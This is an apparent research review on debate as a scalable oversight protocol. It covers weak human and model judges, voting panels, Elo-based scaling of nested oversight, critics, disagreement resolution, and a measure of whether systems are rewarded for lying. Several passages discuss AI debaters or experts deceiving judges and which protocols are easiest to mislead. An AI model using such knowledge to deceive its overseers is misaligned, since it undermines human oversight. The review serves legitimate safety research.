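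Other work from 2026 is more favourable to model judges. *When does debate help a weak judge?* found that debate beat consultancy for model judges above a certain level of capability, including Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-35B. Carro and colleagues point out that another paper by the same researchers, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), also reports null results on code and logic when the critic has no advantage over the judge. These results suggest that the claim "weaker AI models do not" is too broad. It holds for the three small models, but the results for the large ones depend on the model and on what it already knows.

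### Can several weak judges replace a better one?

If better judges are scarce, an overseer might ask several ordinary ones and take a vote. Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting 216 of their participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The members of each group never met, and the researchers only counted their answers. A majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised the final figure to 65.3%, the highest in any of the human experiments, but this was a gain of only two groups out of 72.

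Most of this follows from arithmetic. If three people are each right 58.6% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 62.8% of the time, almost exactly the measured figure. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result, adding more such people brings the majority ever closer to always being right. If each member is right less than half the time, adding members makes the majority steadily worse, which explains why the groups scored below the average individual before the debate. Majority voting moves accuracy further from 50% in either direction, so the panels' gain of 19.4 points overstates how much more they learned from the debate than single judges did.

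Nine independent judges who are each right 58.6% of the time would together be right about 70% of the time, which matches a single informed judge after a debate. So nine pooled judges can substitute for one better judge. But nine misinformed judges, each right 44% of the time, would together be right only about 36% of the time. Real panels showed the same split after the debate. Those with an informed majority were right 83.3% of the time, and those with a misinformed majority 41.7%. An overseer who doesn't already know the answer has no direct way to tell the two kinds of panel apart.

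Weighting judgments by confidence is a partial remedy that can work only if confident judges are right more often. Confident people were right more often after a debate, but models with false beliefs were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, because their confidence followed the assigned belief. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists as an open problem whether weighting human raters' judgments by their stated confidence could improve the training of AI systems.

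### Talking it over

Discussion did not make the judges more accurate. In one experiment, 127 people joined chat rooms of two to four judges for 3 to 10 minutes, and a coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, with six people switching to the right answer and seven to the wrong one, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. The researchers had reason to expect an improvement, because a 2018 experiment had found that even one minute of discussion in small groups made collective answers more accurate.

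In the other experiment, 105 people each joined a room with two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, which argued for opposite answers in messages of at most 50 words. The people did not know what kind of partner they had. Nine people corrected their answers and six made new mistakes, which raised accuracy from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change well within chance. The judges had already read three rounds of argument for both sides, so they probably learned little from a shorter repetition.

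Panels of models were less accurate when they had to reach a consensus. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some told the true belief and some the false one, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the loss came from panels in which two of the three copies had the true belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

The copies tended to side with the majority. When consensus was not required, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When it was required, the figures were 54% and 5%. Having the true belief did not seem to help a judge resist the majority. In panels of three, a lone judge with the true belief gave up the right answer 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the false belief adopted it 18% of the time, though this difference was not significant. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025)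 had already found that discussion among models can lower accuracy even when the stronger models outnumber the weaker ones, and that models often switch from right answers to wrong ones.

Panels of seven copies of one model were no more accurate than panels of three under any of the voting or discussion rules. Condorcet's argument requires independent mistakes, and copies with the same assigned belief tend to make the same mistakes. Discussion did improve the accuracy of seven-judge panels drawn from five different models, from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different demographic profiles, so the improvement could have come from the mix of models or the mix of profiles.

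## Language-model judges of graded strength

No human study has given one fixed set of debates to large groups of people whose abilities differ and are known in advance. This is easy to do with language models, because a researcher can give the same stored transcript to a weak model and a strong one and attribute any difference in their verdicts to the judge. Khan and colleagues did this with a few models judging debates about stories they could not read, and Carro and colleagues did it with eight models judging debates about little-known facts.

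The drawback of using models of different strengths as judges is that a stronger model differs from a weaker one in many ways at once. It usually knows more facts, follows longer arguments and is less affected by the order in which it reads them. "Ability" in these studies combines all of these, while an experimenter working with people could at least try to measure knowledge and reasoning separately.

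### Four judges, nine sets of questions

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind took 128 questions from each of nine question sets and made about five million calls to language models. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

Three of the sets had an information gap, because the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. Besides QuALITY, these were BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and a version of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in which the hidden article was an expert's explanation of the answer. Five sets had no hidden article: the ordinary version of GPQA, MMLU, school mathematics, logic puzzles, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The ninth set used images, and only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge it.

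| Judge | Debate against answering alone, article hidden | Debate against answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | better | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | better | worse |

With the article hidden, stronger judges were generally more accurate under every protocol, and debate helped all but the weakest. Every judge did best when it could read the article. When nothing was hidden, debate helped neither the weakest judge, Gemma, nor the strongest, Gemini Pro 1.5. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, which knew nothing it didn't. They regard the two middle judges as the most informative about oversight, and conclude that debate helped those two slightly or not at all.

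The table is only weak evidence that GPT-3.5 benefited and Gemini Pro 1.0 did not. The two were about equally good judges overall, and p-values of 0.037 and 0.1 are compatible with the same small gain for both.

Consultancy also did worse than debate on the question sets without a hidden article, which earlier work had not shown, though the researchers consider consultancy a weak baseline.

Changes meant to help the judge achieved little. Judges did no better with three rounds than with one. Showing them up to six worked examples made no significant difference, although examples had helped GPT-4-Turbo in Khan's experiments. Asking judges to write out their reasoning before the verdict often made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a weak judge that reasons aloud relies on its own reasoning and disregards the debaters' reasoning, which may be better.

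They also read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The human judges in New York also missed clear arguments for the correct answer, so either kind of judge may fail to use a good refutation. On TruthfulQA, half of the 12 errors involved ambiguous questions, and only three came from the judge's faulty logic or inattention.

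### Debaters who choose their own side

In practice, an AI system would usually argue for the answer it prefers. To imitate this, Kenton and colleagues kept only the consultancies in which the consultant was assigned the answer it would have chosen. In debates, they tracked the debater assigned its preferred answer. Gemini Pro 1.5 preferred the right answer on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images.

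Judges believed the consultant about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. When the consultant faced an opponent, they caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. When no information was hidden from the judges, the two effects cancelled out for the strongest judge, while weaker judges were less accurate with debate than with the consultant alone.

As with Recchia's participants, it is hard for judges to do better than copying an adviser who is usually right. So if accuracy is the only measure, debate looks worst for the judges who most need protection from a wrong adviser.

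### Ratings for judges and debaters

Four judges are too few to draw a curve. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used 13 models as judges and the same 13 as debaters. They borrowed the Elo system, which chess players use to turn results into ratings. If the judge's rating is J and the debaters' rating is D, the probability of a correct verdict is

1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400)).

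A judge rated 400 points above the debaters gives ten correct verdicts for every wrong one. The rating scale is logarithmic, so each extra 100 points multiplies the odds of a correct verdict by about 1.8.

Each model received one rating as a judge and another as a debater, based on the results of every pairing. One model argued both sides of a debate, and it won if the judge chose the wrong answer. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies. These ratings ranged from 1103 for Llama 3.2 3B to 1377 for the version of GPT-4o then in ChatGPT.

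Engels and colleagues expected skill at any game to depend on general ability g in three stages:

- Below a minimum g₁, skill stays at a low level E₁.
- Between g₁ and g₂, skill is E₁ + α(g − g₁), so each point of general ability adds α points of skill.
- Above g₂, skill stays at a high level E₂, because the player has nothing left to learn.

The curve can include flat stages because greater ability does not always change the result. A toddler who becomes slightly cleverer still loses every chess game, and two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw. The researchers checked the curve on a simple counting game with a known winning strategy, and it fitted reasonably well. For each of the other games, they used a statistical criterion that penalizes complexity to decide which flat stages the data justified.

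In debates on TruthfulQA, judges' skill rose with general ability while debaters' skill stayed flat. The pattern was similar on QuALITY and the logic puzzles, but on BoolQ both skills were mostly flat. Debater skill would stay flat if a stronger model improved the liar and the honest debater equally. Flat debater skill also implies that a fixed judge's accuracy does not depend on how much stronger the debaters are. On this evidence, the judge's own ability matters more than the gap between judge and debaters. Khan and Kenton, however, both found that stronger debaters made judges somewhat more accurate.

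The experiment used only 20 questions from each set, so the accuracy of one judge with one debater has a standard error of about 10 points. More importantly, the researchers did not subtract each judge's accuracy without a debate. TruthfulQA hides nothing from the judge, so a model that knows more would score higher on it even without debaters. The rising line therefore shows accuracy after debate but not which judges gained more from it. The QuALITY result is better evidence of judging skill, because those judges could not have known the answers beforehand.

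Engels and colleagues also used the fitted lines to estimate the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every step must succeed. Their estimates generally fall as the gap between the first overseer and the final model widens. At a gap of 400 points, with the best number of steps, debate succeeds 51.7% of the time, compared with 9.4% to 13.5% for the three other games they studied. Debate's lead comes mostly from how the games are scored, because a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. The 400-point gap also exceeds the 274 points between the weakest and strongest models tested, so the estimate depends on the fitted lines continuing unchanged beyond that range.

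### When a critic is worth hearing

Calling a judge "too weak" or "too close" to the debaters explains a result only afterwards. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* looks for a condition that can be measured beforehand. In its version of debate, a proposer writes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic, played by the same model, says whether it agrees and why. The judge sees the problem and the solution and decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison setup, the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic.

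The measure of success is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions. If 74% of solutions were correct, a judge who approved everything would be right 74% of the time but would have a macro-F1 of 0.42. The table gives debate's lead in hundredths of a point. "Checking" is the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked something out for itself.

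| Debater and judge | Problems solved alone | Debate's lead over consultancy | Checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 74%, 65% | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 63%, 13% | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (logic) | 61%, 29% | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 68%, 59% | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
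| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The first three leads are statistically significant and the last two are not. The gap in problem-solving ability between debaters and judges does not explain this difference. Debaters' solve rate was about nine percentage points higher than their judges' in both the first and the fourth pairing, yet debate's lead was ten times as large in the first.

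The researchers found that a better predictor of whether debate helped was how well the critic could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, compared with a judge that saw only the solution. The critic was clearly better in the three pairings where debate helped. In the other two, it was no better than the judge or slightly worse.

The researchers also think the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. The judges in the last two pairings checked less once a critic was present and tended to summarize what each side had said. This second condition has less support than the first because neither was met in those pairings, and a judge who checked everything would still have gained little from a critic no better than itself. Testing the second condition separately would require pairing a good critic with a judge who does not check. The researchers acknowledge that five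 pairings cannot establish a general rule.

The critic also corrected different kinds of mistakes for different judges. The Qwen and Gemini judges had approved too many wrong solutions, and the critic mostly helped them reject these. Opus 4.5 had rejected too many correct solutions, and the critic's opening statement made it 33 percentage points more likely to accept one. Further rounds of argument did not help in any of the three successful pairings.

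### A stronger judge for the same debates

In one follow-up experiment, the researchers changed only the judge, replacing Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3.5-122B on the transcripts of 976 programming problems from the first pairing. They then repeated both judges' runs with a simpler prompt, which left out the instructions to be sceptical of the proposer and to work through an example.

| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead |
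|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 0.140 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.073 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.019 |

This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a protocol can substitute for a judge's ability. Under the original prompt, the stronger judge scored 11 points higher than the weaker one without a critic, but the two were practically equal with one. The weaker judge with a critic even outscored the stronger judge without one. The conclusion also holds when gains are measured as a share of each judge's distance to a perfect score. Under the original prompt, debate closed 46% of that distance for the weaker judge and 17% for the stronger one.

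Telling a judge to be suspicious helps only if it can check its suspicions. The sceptical instructions lowered the weaker judge's score in consultancy, which doubled debate's apparent advantage, so a measured gain from debate can come from a prompt that hurts the baseline. In a sample of debates where this judge had overruled two debaters who were both right, it tended to invent inputs on which the program supposedly failed, often with arithmetic mistakes.

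The debate scores stay near 0.84 because the critic limits them. In the successful pairings, judges who had heard the critic scored within three points of the critic's own score. If a judge checks properly, its gain is therefore roughly the critic's score minus the score the judge would get alone. A stronger judge gains less from the same critic, and a judge gains nothing from a critic no better than itself. A judge who can't check the objections may gain nothing even from a good critic, though these five pairings do not test that.

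How much debate helps "weak judges" therefore depends on the critic. This makes Kenton's results less surprising, since Gemini Pro 1.5 had no critic better informed than itself, and Gemma 7B may have been unable to use the better-informed critics it had.

The critics in these experiments gave their honest opinion and could agree with the proposer. A judge who copied such a critic would match its score without understanding anything, so the experiments provide little evidence about how well judges of different strength handle a critic that lies.

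### Letting the experts settle it

Weak judges may do better if they have less to decide. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a protocol based on human mediation. Two expert models that gave different answers to a question look for the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree. Over up to five turns, each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge then reads the whole exchange and answers. In the comparison debates, neither expert could change sides.

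The questions came from three very hard multiple-choice datasets, and the researchers kept 620 cases where exactly one of the two experts was right. The table gives the average accuracy of two small judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, with each pair of experts.

| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Separate arguments from each expert | 59.3% | 54.6% |
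| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% |
| Copying the better expert every time | 64.4% | 64.9% |

Most of the roughly 30 points that debate appears to add to the judge's unaided accuracy come from narrowing the options to two. Choosing at random between the experts' answers would give 50% accuracy, and debate averaged 49.2% over both pairs. Disagreement resolution averaged 62.1%.

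Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a third, stronger judge for the first pair of experts and ranked the judges within each question set by unaided accuracy. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judge but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger judges. The researchers suggest that stronger judges can get useful information from a conflict, while weak ones find it easier to verify an agreement.

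The evidence for this pattern is weak. Each figure covers 367 questions and has a standard error of nearly 4 points if the two protocols' verdicts are independent, so neither of the stronger judges' results is distinguishable from zero. The ranking of the judges is also unstable. The weakest judge is not the same model in every set, and in one set the two small judges differed by two correct answers out of 126.

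If the pattern is real, it can be explained without any skill in judging. Under disagreement resolution, the experts agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini adopted their agreed answer in 605 of 607. Accuracy then depends almost entirely on how often the experts agree on the truth, whoever the judge is. In debate, the judge always has to choose. A weak judge does better with disagreement resolution because it rarely has to decide, while a stronger judge gives up decisions it could have made well.

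Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts cooperate honestly, and say that both protocols are similarly vulnerable if one does not. Disagreement resolution seems more vulnerable, because a dishonest expert who persuades the honest one leaves nobody to object, while in a debate the opponent must keep objecting until the end.

### Accuracy and the reward for lying

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object to measuring protocols by judge accuracy. They describe a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so a judge who always believed it would be right just as often without overseeing anything. The researchers think the important question is whether a system would be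 rewarded more for telling the truth than for lying.

They propose the agent score difference,

log(p_true) − log(p_false),

where p_true is the probability the judge gives to the true answer when the system argues for it, and p_false is the probability the judge gives to the false answer when the system argues for that instead. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. OpenTrust scores zero, because the judge believes the system either way.

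In a debate where identical debaters write at the same time, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side a given system takes. The two probabilities, p_true and p_false, then add up to 1, and the measure rises and falls with the probability that the judge gives the right answer. The objection therefore doesn't affect most findings about debate. It also matters little for consultancy with sides assigned by coin flip, because the judge's average probability on the right answer is then 0.5 + (p_true − p_false)/2. It matters most when the systems choose what to argue, as in disagreement resolution and in Kenton's experiments with consultants who chose their side, because a judge can look accurate there merely by trusting them.

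Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They used a quadratic score instead of a logarithmic one, and halving it gives p_true minus p_false. That difference was 0.62 when the judge answered alone and between 0.68 and 0.71 in debate. In consultancy it was 0.14 to 0.18, so the judge believed a lying consultant nearly as readily as an honest one. It was 0.61 when the judge read one argument and could not ask questions, so questioning the consultant seems to have made this judge easier to mislead.

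One weakness of the measure is that its result depends on how well a model lies when prompted to. The study also used a single judge model, so it does not show whether stronger judges create a larger incentive to be honest.

### From model judges to people

Companies already use models to rate other models' answers during training, and studies with judges of graded strength apply directly to these raters. It is harder to tell whether a weak model is a reasonable stand-in for a person who knows less than the system they are overseeing.

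The main argument for using models as judges is that they have so far agreed with human judges on the broadest findings, such as debate's advantage over a single adviser when the judge cannot see the text. Researchers can also use models to isolate a cause, as in the experiment with the two Qwen judges, and to find out cheaply which human experiments are worth running.

The case against using weak models in place of human judges is that their weaknesses differ from people's. GPT-3.5 knows more law and medicine than most people but follows long arguments badly, whereas the non-programmers in the coding pilots knew nothing about code but were still good at noticing contradictions. Khan's human judges also judged debates better than GPT-4-Turbo did, although the two were about equally good at answering questions when given the story. Kenton and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible,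 because models get far more practice answering questions than judging debates. If they are right, some training in judging could change the results a great deal.

Model judges have biases that people may not share. Kenton's judges often favored an answer because of its position, more so in debate than under other protocols. The Gemini judges seemed to underrate GPT-3.5 as a debater, and the researchers think these judges may favor text from their own family of models. In the proposer-critic study, the judge and debater came from the same company in all five pairings and probably had similar training. Such a judge may follow the critic's explanations more easily than a person would, and may also share the critic's mistakes.

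Nor do models start where people start, since researchers can only imitate false beliefs like those of Carro's participants by instructing the model.

The relation between the critic's advantage and the judge's gain is the finding most likely to hold for people. It rests mainly on the fact that a judge can't learn from someone who knows no more than they do. The numbers are much less likely to transfer, since deleting a few instructions from the prompt halved debate's lead for one judge. The minimum ability human judges need is also unknown, because it depends on whether they can check an objection, which a model's benchmark score does not measure.

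Testing this on people would not be very expensive. Groups of high and low measured ability could judge the same debates from stored transcripts. Detecting a 10-point difference between the groups' gains would take roughly 2,400 verdicts. If each verdict took 11 minutes, as a COVID-19 debate did, and judges earned $35 an hour, as Khan's did, the judging would take 440 hours and cost about $15,000 in pay.
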